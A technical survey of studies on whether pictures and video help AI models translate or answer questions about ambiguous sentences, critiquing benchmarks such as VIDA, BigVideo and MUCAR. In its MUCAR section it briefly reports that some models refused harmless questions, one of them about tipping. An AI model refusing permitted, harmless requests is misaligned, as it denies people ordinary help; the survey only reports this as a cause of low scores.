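Pan and colleagues started with 26,452 sentence-picture pairs, nearly all from 3AM and the rest from MMA, a set of questions about ambiguous sentences. They used GPT-4o to remove pairs whose text and picture didn't match, which left 14,993. They then gave each remaining sentence, without its picture, to two other language models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, and kept the 2,500 that both classified as ambiguous. Only a sixth of the matched pairs passed this last step, although most came from 3AM, which was built for ambiguity. The 3AM caption "A lot of rolls of toilet paper", for example,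 needs no picture.

VIDA has three parts. In 1,932 captions, single words or phrases are ambiguous. Another 312 short sentences are ambiguous as a whole, often because of an idiom. For example, someone who has "got a green thumb" may be good at gardening or may literally have a green thumb. The remaining 256 captions contain what Pan and colleagues call collective nouns, general words like "object" that the picture makes more specific.

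### Scoring phrases and sentences

GPT-4o drafted a Chinese reference translation for every sentence, using the text, the picture and a note about the ambiguity. Two native speakers checked all 2,500 drafts and corrected them where necessary. Pan and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether a translation conveys the intended meaning of a marked phrase. The judge receives the reference and a description of that meaning, so it doesn't need the picture.

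Phrase accuracy is the share of marked phrases that a model translates correctly. Sentence accuracy is the share of sentences in which it translates every marked phrase correctly. The two differ most for the word-level captions, which have 1.8 marked phrases on average. Pan and colleagues set aside 1,352 of these captions for training, leaving 1,148 for testing.

| Part of the test set | Items | Qwen3.5-27B, phrases | Qwen3.5-27B, sentences | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, phrases | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, sentences |
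|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 580 | 68.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Sentence-level | 312 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| Collective nouns | 256 | 19.9% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 16.0% |
| All | 1,148 | 57.3% | 46.5% | 54.9% | 44.5% |

Because each sentence has only one picture, some correct answers may match the reading the model would choose from the text alone. Adding the picture raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, or about 96 sentences. Of these, 67 were sentence-level items, where accuracy rose from 35.6% to 57.1%. On the other 836 items, the gain was only about 29 sentences, or 3.5 points. The picture therefore made little difference to a recent model on most of VIDA, and the low overall score doesn't by itself show why.

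### What counts as a wrong translation

One possible reason is that some items don't need their picture. DeepSeek-V3 confirmed 94% of the sentences that Qwen-Max labeled ambiguous, and Qwen-Max confirmed 88% of DeepSeek-V3's. But both models could tend to label too many phrases ambiguous, and 1.8 ambiguous phrases in an average caption of 11 words is a lot. Pan and colleagues say they manually ensured that every item depends on its picture. However, the annotators' three criteria were whether the translation resolved the ambiguity, read fluently and preserved the meaning. None of these criteria covered whether the source sentence was ambiguous, and the annotators discarded no items.

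The references may also be too narrow. An annotator who sees GPT-4o's draft and its explanation will tend to accept a reasonable reading even if another would do as well. The judge then applies that reading to every model. It seems to do so reliably, since its agreement with human judgements on a random sample of 500 items had a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Pan and colleagues rescored one model with a judge built on Llama 3.1, the model's sentence accuracy rose only from 46.1% to 47.7%. But the original judge was trained on VIDA's own references and on rejected translations from the same pipeline. Its agreement with humans shows that it can recognise the listed meaning, but doesn't establish that every other translation is wrong.

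This matters most for the collective nouns. In one example, a woman holds an "object" that is a paddle in the picture. A fine-tuned model used the Chinese word for "object", which Pan and colleagues count as an error. But a translator who respects the writer's choice of a general word would normally use the Chinese equivalent. With "bat", by contrast, a French translator has to pick one of two words. Accuracy on the collective nouns was at most 16%, which may mostly show that models translate general words with general words.

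Without the collective nouns, Qwen3.5-27B resolves about 56% of the sentences and Gemma-4-26B-A4B about 53%. These figures seem fairer, though the doubts about the other items still apply.

### Training models to reason about the picture

Pan and colleagues also tested whether models translate better if they learn to write out how the picture settles the meaning. In each training example, the model describes the relevant parts of the picture, drafts a translation and lists any phrases that are still ambiguous. It then consults the picture again, changes only those phrases, and repeats the check. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the translations alone. Both kinds of training used only word-level captions. The table shows sentence accuracy.

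| Model | Training | Word-level | Sentence-level | Collective nouns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | None | 46.6% | 50.0% | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Translations only | 50.2% | 55.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Written-out reasoning | 51.4% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 46.4% | 51.3% | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Translations only | 49.3% | 52.6% | 14.5% | 42.5% |
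| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Written-out reasoning | 46.9% | 60.3% | 27.5% | 46.1% |

Reasoning raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy by 9 points, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 4 of them, and about three-quarters of the rest comes from collective nouns. With reasoning, this small model beats Qwen3.5-27B overall, but without the collective nouns it falls about 2 points behind. The reasoning routine may have taught it to replace general words with what the picture shows, which earns points on the collective-noun items. Pan and colleagues ran the tests with missing or random pictures only on the untrained models, so it isn't clear how much more the trained models rely on the image.

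The gain on sentence-level items is more convincing, because an idiom has a plainly wrong reading. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score 7.7 points above ordinary fine-tuning, but InternVL3-8B gained only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Reasoning can also make a correct answer wrong. Pan and colleagues examined 126 cases in which a model was right after ordinary fine-tuning but wrong after training on reasoning. In 109 of them, the model started with the right interpretation and then switched to a wrong one. For example, it first interpreted "iPod's touch" as a kind of touch screen and then as someone physically touching the device. It misread the picture in only 4 cases.

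### Looking for the ambiguity first

The routine could be shorter for sentences that aren't ambiguous. In *Detect, Disambiguate, and Translate*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a method called DeDiT, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet first named any word that might cause confusion in the target language. If there was one, the model had to explain what the picture shows about it before translating. Otherwise it translated directly.

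| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Multi30K, average BLEU | CoMMuTE, output closer to the correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.7 | – |
| Text and picture | 39.2 | 82.5% |
| DeDiT | 42.7 | 85.6% |

On Multi30K, adding the picture alone made the translations less similar to the references. The loss was largest in French, where BLEU fell from 53.0 to 47.9. DeDiT more than made up for the loss. On CoMMuTE, Liu and colleagues checked whether the model's own translation was more similar to the correct reference or to the one for the other reading. Claude's translation was closer to the correct reference 82.5% of the time, far above chance, so it was using the picture even without DeDiT's extra steps. With those steps, it must have been right for both pictures on at least 71% of the sentences, compared with at least 65% without them.

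Liu and colleagues conclude that pictures can interfere with the translation of unambiguous sentences. That is plausible, but in DeDiT the model has the picture from the start, and for these sentences it skips only the written explanation. The improvement may therefore come from the extra instructions. Running the same steps without a picture would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the picture.

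Liu and colleagues also measured how well models detect ambiguity, using Multimodal Lexical Translation, the older list of ambiguous words in context. Claude detected 70% of the words for German and 73% for French. But Futeral and colleagues found that the sentence generally settles the meaning of these words, and Liu and colleagues define a word as ambiguous only if the context leaves its meaning open. By that definition, a good detector should skip many of the words on the list, so the test partly rewards incorrect detections.

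They fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaVA-7B, on explanations that Claude wrote for the Multi30K training captions. This raised its CoMMuTE score from 64.1% to 67.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning on Multi30K left it at 63.8%. Claude saw the correct translation when it wrote the explanations. Since Multi30K captions can usually be translated without their pictures, Claude probably attributed some translation choices to the picture when the caption alone was enough to make them.

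### Deciding from the words whether to use the picture

Wang and colleagues do withhold the picture. Their router, PreVIR, estimates from the English sentence *x* alone the probability that it is vision-needed. The translation model receives the picture *v* only if this probability is at least one half:

translation = *M*(*x*, *v*) if *P*(vision-needed | *x*) ≥ 0.5, otherwise *M*(*x*).

To train and test it, they applied their three-way distinction to 3,053 sentences from 3AM, VIDA and CoMMuTE. Two language models labelled each sentence without seeing its picture, and GPT-5.5 scored their answers when they disagreed. For sentences whose meaning remained open, an image-matching program checked whether the picture fitted one reading clearly better than the others. If it didn't, a human reviewer decided. Two students then screened all 3,300 candidates and rejected 247, leaving the final 3,053.

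Wang and colleagues tried a simpler trigger, a list of ambiguous words. It flagged 69% of the sentences whose ambiguity the text resolves as needing the picture, but only 48% of the vision-needed ones. In "A baseball pitcher is throwing a pitch", "pitcher" and "pitch" each have several meanings, but each makes the other clear. A list can't account for this, and it also misses ambiguous words that aren't on it. PreVIR flagged 12% of the text-resolved sentences and 85% of the vision-needed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was just prompted to decide, was almost as accurate overall but missed more than a quarter of the vision-needed sentences.

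PreVIR missed the ambiguous sentence "I know – good job there are showers". Without the picture, Qwen3.5-9B translated "showers" as shower rooms. With the picture, it correctly translated the word as rain, and the COMET score rose from 55.4 to 86.1. Showing an unnecessary picture usually lowers the score less than leaving out a needed one. In an example about a baseball player sliding into home plate, the score dropped by 3.3 points.

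### Needing a picture and profiting from one

The test set has 344 sentences. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's COMET scores without pictures and with every picture. It also includes an "oracle", which compares both translations with the reference and keeps the one made with the picture only if it scores higher.

| Label | Sentences | Text only | Always with picture | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 104 | 89.19 | 89.51 | 90.70 |
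| Ambiguity resolved by the text | 78 | 87.31 | 87.45 | 88.56 |
| Vision-needed | 162 | 82.79 | 86.85 | 87.96 |
| All | 344 | 85.75 | 87.79 | 88.93 |

On the vision-needed sentences, pictures raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by 4.5 points and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's by 3.9, both close to Qwen3.5-9B's gain of 4.1. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B gained only 2.0 points, and pictures lowered its score on unambiguous sentences by 2.9.

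No real system could work like the oracle, because it needs the correct translation in advance. A router given all the human-checked labels would score 87.66, only slightly above PreVIR's 87.47, so the oracle's lead doesn't come from better labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that needing a picture and benefiting from one are related but not identical, because the benefit also depends on how informative the picture is and how well the model can use it. The oracle used the translation made with the picture for 143 sentences, so at least 19 of the 162 vision-needed sentences gained nothing from the picture.

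But much of the oracle's lead is probably luck. For each sentence, the oracle takes the higher of the scores with and without the picture. Its lead over the text-only average is therefore the average gain from adding the picture, with losses counted as zero. Its lead over the average with pictures is the average loss from adding the picture, with gains counted as zero.

| Label | Average gain | Average loss | Difference |
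|---|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 1.51 | 1.19 | +0.32 |
| Ambiguity resolved by the text | 1.25 | 1.11 | +0.14 |
| Vision-needed | 5.17 | 1.11 | +4.06 |

The losses are almost the same in all three groups. The gains are only slightly larger than the losses in the first two rows, but noticeably larger for vision-needed sentences. The pattern in the first two rows is what one would expect if an unneeded picture only changed the wording slightly, sometimes bringing it closer to the reference and sometimes moving it further away. The oracle keeps only the changes that happen to bring it closer.

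A system that can use pictures for only a small share of sentences still has to account for how much each picture is likely to help. When Wang and colleagues allowed pictures for only 10% or 20% of the sentences, a program that predicts how difficult a sentence is to translate chose those sentences better than PreVIR did. From 30% on, PreVIR chose better.

### Why low accuracy on VIDA fits a clear gain from pictures

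By the judge's standard, Qwen3.5-27B translates fewer than half of VIDA's test sentences fully correctly, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B clearly benefits from pictures in the router study. These results are largely compatible because the first measures accuracy and the second measures improvement in average quality. Qwen3.5-27B's translations on VIDA had an average COMET score of 86.4 despite their many errors. Qwen3.5-9B could therefore also have left many ambiguities unresolved while scoring 86.9 on vision-needed sentences.

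COMET gains can be roughly converted into shares of sentences corrected. On VIDA, the picture raised Qwen3.5-27B's COMET score by 1.8 points and its sentence accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, or about 21 COMET points for each additional correct sentence. The figure for Gemma-4-26B-A4B is 19. At a similar rate, a gain of 4.1 points would mean that the picture repaired about a fifth of the vision-needed sentences, close to Qwen3.5-27B's gain of 21 percentage points on VIDA's sentence-level items. The estimate is crude because a picture can also change the COMET score without resolving any ambiguity.

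The selection of sentences also differs. Wang and colleagues took many of theirs from VIDA and 3AM but relabelled them, checked that the picture favoured one reading, and put sentences whose meaning is clear from the text alone in a separate group. They also added sentences from CoMMuTE, whose pictures are unusually clear. Pictures should therefore help more on this set than on VIDA as a whole, where they helped little with word-level captions and collective nouns. Current models thus use pictures to resolve some ambiguities they would otherwise get wrong, but leave many unresolved. The number is uncertain because VIDA probably counts some acceptable translations as failures.

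### Very short texts and labels in figures

If pictures help mainly when the words are insufficient, they should help more with very short texts. Musacchio, Siciliani and colleagues (2025) tested this for English and Italian in *Is Multimodality still Required for Multimodal Machine Translation?*, using the 1,000 captions of Multi30K's 2016 test set and 400 terms of one or a few words from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary with pictures. On its own, "remote" could mean "distant" or a device for changing television channels. The table shows how much the score changed when the model also received the picture.

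| Model | Captions into Italian, BLEU | Captions into English, BLEU | Short terms into Italian, % correct | Short terms into English, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | −0.2 | +0.9 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +0.1 | +1.6 | 0.0 | +7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | +1.2 | +2.2 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.3 | −0.4 | −5.8 | −16.0 |

The largest Qwen model gained 6 points on short terms in both directions. This fits the expectation that short texts benefit more, but the columns don't directly show it because BLEU and the share of correct terms are different scales. Llama 4 Scout's large losses are partly due to the format of its answers. With a picture, it more often listed several alternatives or explained its reasoning, and Musacchio and colleagues counted only an exact match as correct.

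They also noticed that pictures can mislead the models. Italian captions about American football used the word "football", and the models tended to keep it when translating into English without the picture. When they had the picture, the models often wrote "rugby" instead.

Without a picture, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B translated the captions into Italian with a BLEU score of 47.9, while Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model of the same size and architecture, scored 41.3. Musacchio and colleagues suggest that training on image captions improves the translation of captions in general. A study that compares a vision-language model with a text-only one may therefore attribute to the picture a benefit that comes from training. Pan and colleagues made such a comparison for their smaller models, although random pictures also lowered those models' scores. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B,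 they compared each model with and without the picture, which avoids this problem.

Short text doesn't always need a picture, however. Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *IMGMT*, collected diagrams, maps and infographics from Wikimedia Commons whose labels exist in several of 129 languages. The labels have only 9 characters on average. In one experiment, four models received the exact English labels as text, either with the full figure, with an image of the labels alone in their original positions, or with no image. These are the chrF scores:

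| Model | Full figure | Labels only | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 60.2 |

The figure made almost no difference to three of the models, and Qwen3.5 did significantly better without it. But about 60% of the labels are proper names, and a label's meaning can be clear from the other labels in the same figure. Uramová and colleagues conclude that their dataset isn't well suited to measuring what an image contributes. The figure could still help models translate a few ambiguous labels without visibly changing the average score. Similarly, native speakers in Villa-Cueva and colleagues' study preferred translations made with the picture even though chrF++ barely changed.

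## Video as context for translation and interpreting

Film dialogue often makes sense only with the scene in view. The Japanese line 放せ can mean "Let me go!" or "Drop it!", and a viewer can tell which by seeing whether someone has grabbed the speaker or is holding a gun. A single frame would probably be enough to translate that line, but a video can also show an action, the order of events and whose mouth is moving. When a cook says "I'm dusting the board," a French translator needs *fariner* if the cook is sprinkling flour on it and *épousseter* if the cook is brushing it clean. A still of a half-floured board fits both, while a video shows whether the cook is adding flour or removing it. With video, researchers therefore also need to check whether the model uses the sequence or whether one frame would have been enough.

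*Multimodal Machine Translation through Visuals and Speech* (Sulubacak, Caglayan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between translating descriptions of a video and translating transcripts of what people say in it. Descriptions are much like image captions and can usually be translated without the video, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that noise mostly worked as well as video features on VaTeX. Researchers looking for ambiguity therefore turned to subtitles.

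### Subtitles from films and television

Li, Shimizu and colleagues (2022) collected 39,880 Japanese subtitles with English counterparts and ten-second clips for *VISA*. They first kept only subtitles containing a word with clearly different dictionary senses. Crowd workers then judged, without the video, whether each line was ambiguous to translate into English. Of the lines on which at least two of three workers agreed, they called 69% unambiguous, although every line contained a word with several senses. They judged about 13% ambiguous because of such a word and 12% because the speaker had left out a subject or object, which is common in Japanese.

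The researchers trained a 2021 translation model with and without video features. Adding both motion and object features lowered the METEOR score from 24.7 to 22.3 on lines with an ambiguous word and raised it from 18.5 to 20.1 on lines with an omission. BLEU scores on both sets were all below 8. Translations this poor are weak evidence about disambiguation, because a model must be able to translate both readings before video can help it select the right one.

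Li, Shimizu and colleagues also found that many clips show only the speaker's face, which may reveal an emotion but not the object being discussed, and that the model doesn't identify who is speaking. In one scene with an armed man and a woman, the missing subject is "I" if the man says the line and "you" if the woman does. Such lines are ambiguous but don't require vision.

In *Video-Helpful Multimodal Machine Translation*, Li, Shimizu and colleagues (2023) used video to select the test items for their next dataset, EVA. They looked for identical Japanese or Chinese subtitles that had different English counterparts in different scenes, and chose pairs whose English versions differed in meaning but still matched the source. Crowd workers, who didn't need to know Japanese or Chinese, then saw one clip and both English lines. The researchers kept an item if at least two of three workers linked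 the clip only to the correct line. This produced 2,138 Japanese and 1,470 Chinese test items.

The selection makes the video much more likely to help, but not all the items are ambiguous in the narrow sense. In a sample of 50, about 30% depended on an omission, 30% on emotion and only 20% on a word with several senses. For example, 聞こえますか usually means "Can you hear me?", but "Is there anyone?" sounds more natural as the first sentence of a phone call. The English reference translations are also unusual because most of the soundtracks were in English, so many of the Japanese and Chinese lines were probably translations themselves. The researchers removed the sound because it could have revealed the answer.

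Their model, SAFA, uses selective attention, the method Li, Lv and colleagues had tested on images. It raised BLEU from 14.0 to 15.4 for Japanese and from 26.3 to 27.6 for Chinese. However, its training also gave extra weight to subtitles with several known translations, while the text-only model's training did not. Without the extra weight, the gains from video were 1.1 points for Japanese and 0.5 for Chinese. These are fairer estimates, but they could still reflect regularisation because the comparison didn't include mismatched video.

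Adding the neighbouring subtitles to the text-only model instead raised BLEU by only 0.1 points in both languages. Li, Shimizu and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't use them because it had no information about who said what. The model was also small and trained from scratch, and a current language model might benefit much more from the surrounding dialogue. Some lines that need the video when translated alone may not need it when the full script is available.

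### Ambiguous and unambiguous subtitles compared

To show whether video helps with ambiguity in particular, a test set also needs unambiguous sentences. In *BigVideo*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 4.5 million English–Chinese subtitle pairs from YouTube and the Chinese platform Xigua. They sampled 400 videos for the test set, and four professional speakers of both languages removed sentences unrelated to the video, corrected the Chinese and marked ambiguous words. Of the remaining 2,394 sentences, 877 (37%) were ambiguous.

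One example is the sentence "Clear shot could also get you used to the air flow of the courts," from a badminton video. A text-only system translated "clear shot" as a clear camera shot and "courts" as courts of law. With video, the translations became a clear stroke and sports courts. This was an improvement, but it still missed that a "clear" is a high, deep shot.

The table shows BLEU scores for all three datasets. The EVA scores are for SAFA without the extra weight on ambiguous subtitles, and the BigVideo scores are for the best system trained only on BigVideo.

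| Test set | Text only | With video |
|---|---|---|
| VISA, ambiguous word | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| VISA, omission | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| EVA, Japanese–English | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| EVA, Chinese–English | 26.3 | 26.8 |
| BigVideo, ambiguous | 43.6 | 44.5 |
| BigVideo, unambiguous | 44.2 | 44.4 |

On BigVideo's ambiguous sentences, the COMET score also rose, from 33.1 to 35.8, while on unambiguous sentences it fell slightly, from 39.8 to 39.5. (Kang and colleagues used an older version of COMET, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones in the 80s.) More text did not substitute for the video. When the researchers first trained the text-only model on another 20 million sentence pairs, its score rose by 1.5 points on unambiguous sentences but only 0.3 on ambiguous ones.

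However, video helped resolve only a few ambiguities. The text-only system produced the annotators' exact translation for 23.0% of the 745 marked terms and the video system for 25.0%, a difference of about 15 terms. Exact matching counts synonyms as errors, so both figures are probably too low. Human judges also saw little difference. On 100 ambiguous sentences, three judges rated the two translations equal in 65% of cases and preferred the text-only one in 15%, which leaves about 19% for the video system. With some 300 judgements, a lead of 19% to 15% could easily be due to chance.

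Kang and colleagues also replaced the correct videos with mismatched ones. All the scores fell, and BLEU and COMET fell more on ambiguous sentences than on unambiguous ones. This shows that the content of the videos affected the translations. Some of the drop must have come from the wrong videos harming the translations, since scores also fell on unambiguous sentences, where the correct videos had hardly helped.

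### Sequence or single frame?

None of these comparisons shows that a model used the order of events. Two of the systems that Kang and colleagues tested couldn't have done so. They were designed for images, so the researchers averaged the features of up to 12 frames into one vector:

*v* = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) / *n*.

The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so shuffling them can't change the translation. The systems that use this average scored 34.5 and 34.8 on COMET for the ambiguous sentences, compared with 33.1 for text alone. A system that received the frames as a sequence scored 34.8, and one with features from SlowFast, a network trained to recognise actions, scored 35.0. An additional training objective that matched texts with their videos raised these last two scores to 35.8 and 35.2, so the best system used features from still frames. Most of the benefit of video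 on BigVideo seems to come from what is in the scene, such as a badminton court, rather than from the order of events.

The earlier paper *Keyframe Segmentation and Positional Encoding for Video-guided Machine Translation Challenge 2020* (Hirasawa, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a system that beat a text-only baseline using features from key frames and a code for each frame's position. The paper attributes the gain to both changes together, so it may have come entirely from better frames rather than from the position codes.

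A more direct method is to alter the video without changing the model, as Elliott did with images. Researchers who study general video understanding use several such tests.

| Change to the video | If the score falls | If the score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the frames | Order mattered, or the strange input confused the model | The model didn't need the order for this score |
| Reverse the frames | The direction of events mattered, or the strange input confused the model | The model didn't need the direction for this score |
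| Keep one frame | The other frames added something | One frame was enough for this score |

A model's score can stay the same when the video frames are shuffled even if the model depends heavily on the video. If it translates 放せ as "Drop it!" because the video shows a gun, it will do so with the frames in any order. Only removing or replacing the video can show whether the model uses it.

Reversing a clip can be more informative than shuffling it if the reversal changes the correct translation. For example, a clip of a cook flouring a board looks like a cook brushing flour off when played backwards, so the correct translation of "I'm dusting the board" changes. Suppose a test consists of such items, each with two possible answers, and a researcher scores the reversed clips by the original answers. A model that follows the order perfectly will get 0%, one that ignores the order will get the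 same score as before, and one that is merely confused by the reversal will get about 50%. For most sentences, though, reversing the clip doesn't change the correct translation.

The score on a single-frame test depends on how the frame is chosen. A middle or random frame may miss the moment that settles the meaning, so a low score doesn't prove that the model needs the sequence. Picking the best frame after seeing the answers can inflate the score. If a model guessed independently between two answers for each of 12 frames, at least one guess would be right with a probability of 1 − (1/2)¹², or 99.98%. For a fair test, researchers have to choose the frame without knowing the answer.

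Single frames were a strong baseline on older video benchmarks. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022), Lei, Berg and Bansal trained a model on one frame at a time, and it beat earlier models trained on several frames. At test time, it combined several frames without using their order. Cores and colleagues later built TVBench (2024) from questions that require knowing the order of events. Most of the models they tested did little better than guessing, though a few did clearly better. This result shows that the earlier benchmarks had hidden a weakness, but the models tested are now old, so it does not show that current models still have it.

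### Choosing whether to use the video

If many subtitles don't need the video, a system could save work by leaving it out for those subtitles. Guan and colleagues built two systems that adapt their use of video to the sentence, SHIFT (2025) and DART (2026). As Wang and colleagues describe them, SHIFT translates from either the text alone or the text with key frames, but it chooses only after encoding the candidate frames. DART is a single model that always receives the video and learns either to translate directly or to base the translation on visual cues.

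It is tempting to read the share of sentences for which such a system chooses the video as the share that need it. But the choice also includes false alarms. If *s* is the share of sentences that need the video, *r* the share of these that the system detects and *f* its false-alarm rate on the rest, then

selection rate = *s* · *r* + (1 − *s*) · *f*.

Wang and colleagues' image router, PreVIR, shows how much the share of sentences for which a picture is requested can differ from the share that need one. On their test set, the two were about equal. But if only 2% of sentences needed a picture, the same detection rate (85%) and false-alarm rate (12%) would lead PreVIR to request one for 13.5% of sentences, and seven out of eight requests would be unnecessary. A selection rate alone therefore can't show how often SHIFT's frames help. Measuring that would require translating the selected sentences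 both with and without the frames. With DART, even a direct translation may depend on the video, since the model receives it either way.

Deciding whether visual input is needed before processing any of it takes less computation. PreVIR translated 19% to 46% more sentences per second than a system that always used the picture, and the speedup could be larger for video, which has many frames to encode. However, a router that uses only the text can't detect when a clip shows only the speaker's face. A system like SHIFT could in principle reject such a clip, because it has already processed the frames.

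### Interpreting speech with a camera

Live interpreting adds time pressure, and the speaker may refer to things in the room. In Italian, *Passami la chiave* can be a request for a key or a wrench, and a workshop in the background makes the wrench more likely. *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (Fantinuoli, 2025) describes a prototype that recognises speech, translates it and speaks the translation while a webcam watches the scene. The prototype takes a still image when the scene changes noticeably, rather than processing continuous video.

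Fantinuoli wrote or selected 120 short utterances, paired each with an image, and had GPT-4o translate them. In 40 of them, a word has several senses, as in "The doctor gave him a plaster." Another 40 leave a person's gender open, so "doctor" could be *dottore* or *dottoressa* in Italian. The last 40 have an ambiguous structure, such as "Paul bought green shirts and shoes", where the shoes may or may not be green. The model received the words either alone or with a written description of the image, the image itself, or a description of an unrelated scene. The table shows the share of correct translations. Guessing would give 50%.

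| Ambiguity | Words only | With description | With image | With unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | 52.5% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Gender | 57.5% | 70.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Structure | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

The gain on word senses is large, and with the description it is clearly more than chance would explain. The gains on gender are not statistically significant with only 40 items. In several cases, the description left out the person's gender although the image showed it, so a more specific request might help.

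Descriptions did better than images on word senses, but the prompt with the description also told the model to resolve ambiguities. That instruction could explain part of the difference.

Fantinuoli argues that the failure on structural ambiguity occurred because images can't supply the grammatical constraints needed to parse a sentence. This seems too pessimistic, since a photograph of green shirts and brown shoes does show which reading is right, and Fantinuoli chose the images to make the structure clear. More likely, the descriptions omitted the relevant detail, or GPT-4o didn't connect it with the grammar. The test is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from images, because the 95% confidence interval for the 55% score with images runs from 40% to 69%.

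Fantinuoli concludes that misleading visual input does no harm compared with having none, but the "adversarial" descriptions in the test were random and unrelated rather than contradictory. A description of a key when the speaker wants a wrench would be a harder test, and this mix-up could easily happen in a workshop with both on the table. The prototype also can't reliably identify which of several visible people is speaking, a problem Li, Shimizu and colleagues had also found with film subtitles.

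## Questions about ambiguous sentences, requests and images

The Malay sentence *Pasukan itu angkat bendera putih* means "The team raised a white flag." The team may have surrendered or just held up a white flag. The English sentence has the same two readings, so a translation can't show whether a model understood which reading the picture supports, but the answer to a direct question can.

*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,278 questions about ambiguous sentences in English (582), Chinese (364) and Malay (332). Most of the sentences come with two pictures, one for each reading, and the model picks an answer from a list. The annotators wrote the questions so that neither the sentence nor the picture would be enough on its own. The researchers tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The abstract reports a substantial gap between the models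 and humans, but the paper gives no human score.

An earlier test with the same design, *MMA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2024), does have a human score. It paired each ambiguous text with two pictures and tested 25 models. People answered correctly for both pictures 89.0% of the time, while the models as a group did so 53.2% of the time, about 36 points lower. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, reached 78.9%, about 10 points below people if that is the same score.

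### Why both answers have to be right

The pair score in these tests, like the joint score for CoMMuTE, is the share of pairs for which both answers are right. Suppose a model follows the picture for 30 of 100 sentences and gives the same answer to both pictures for the other 70. It answers 60 + 70 = 130 of the 200 questions correctly, or 65%, but its pair score is only 30%. A model that always gives the same answer to both pictures gets 50% of the single questions right, but its pair score is 0%.

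DeepSeek-VL-Tiny, one of the models in MUCAR, comes very close to the extreme case. On sentences with an ambiguous structure, it answered 48.6% of the single questions correctly but never got both questions in a pair right. GPT-4o scored 65.4% on single questions and 41.1% on pairs for the same type of sentence. These scores correspond to getting both answers right for 44 of 107 pairs, one right for 52 and neither right for 11. If each question has two options, as in the published examples, getting exactly one right means giving the same answer to both pictures. GPT-4o apparently did this for about half of the pairs.

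### Word senses and sentence structure

MUCAR divides its sentences into seven types. Polysemy covers related meanings, including literal and figurative ones, such as those of "white flag". Homonymy covers unrelated meanings, such as a river bank and a financial bank. The table shows three models' pair scores, followed by their accuracy on single questions.

| Type of ambiguity | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ | DeepSeek-VL-Tiny |
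|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemy | 36.4% / 61.5% | 42.9% / 69.9% | 0.0% / 44.7% |
| Homonymy | 44.4% / 64.0% | 46.5% / 70.2% | 6.0% / 51.2% |
| Grammar | 41.1% / 65.4% | 30.9% / 64.7% | 0.0% / 48.6% |
| Semantics | 44.2% / 64.3% | 33.3% / 61.9% | 2.3% / 48.8% |
| Specialised knowledge | 47.7% / 70.5% | 37.5% / 60.9% | 6.8% / 47.4% |
| Cultural background | 28.6% / 47.1% | 22.0% / 60.0% | 0.0% / 49.4% |
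| Text and image both ambiguous | 21.7% / 53.2% | 25.8% / 54.3% | 16.5% / 54.0% |
| All | 35.0% / 60.1% | 37.3% / 63.3% | 6.8% / 50.1% |

InternVL did much better on homonymy than on grammar, but GPT-4o did about equally well on both. In MMA, the models overall did best on lexical ambiguity (words with several senses) and worst on syntactic ambiguity.

GPT-4o's grammar results also contradict Fantinuoli's claim that images can't supply what a model needs to resolve an ambiguous structure. A model that guessed would get both answers in a pair wrong about as often as both right, but GPT-4o got both right for 44 pairs and both wrong for 11, so the pictures clearly helped it with some structures. When Fantinuoli had GPT-4o translate 40 structurally ambiguous sentences, the benefit was too small to detect.

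The ranking of the models is less reliable, because Wang, Kang and colleagues don't seem to have scored every model on the same items. For the last type in the table, GPT-4o's percentage is consistent with a total of 97 groups of questions, InternVL's with 62 and Llama 3.2 Vision's with 71.

Some scores are also too low for poor disambiguation alone to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 16% of the homonymy questions correctly, although always choosing the same reading would give about 50%. It probably refused many questions or answered in the wrong format. Another model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, refused to answer a harmless question about tipping.

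The language of the instructions also affected some models' accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision correctly answered about 61% of the questions in the first six types with English instructions, but about 52% with Chinese or Malay instructions. InternVL's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

### Earlier tests with videos, pictures and puns

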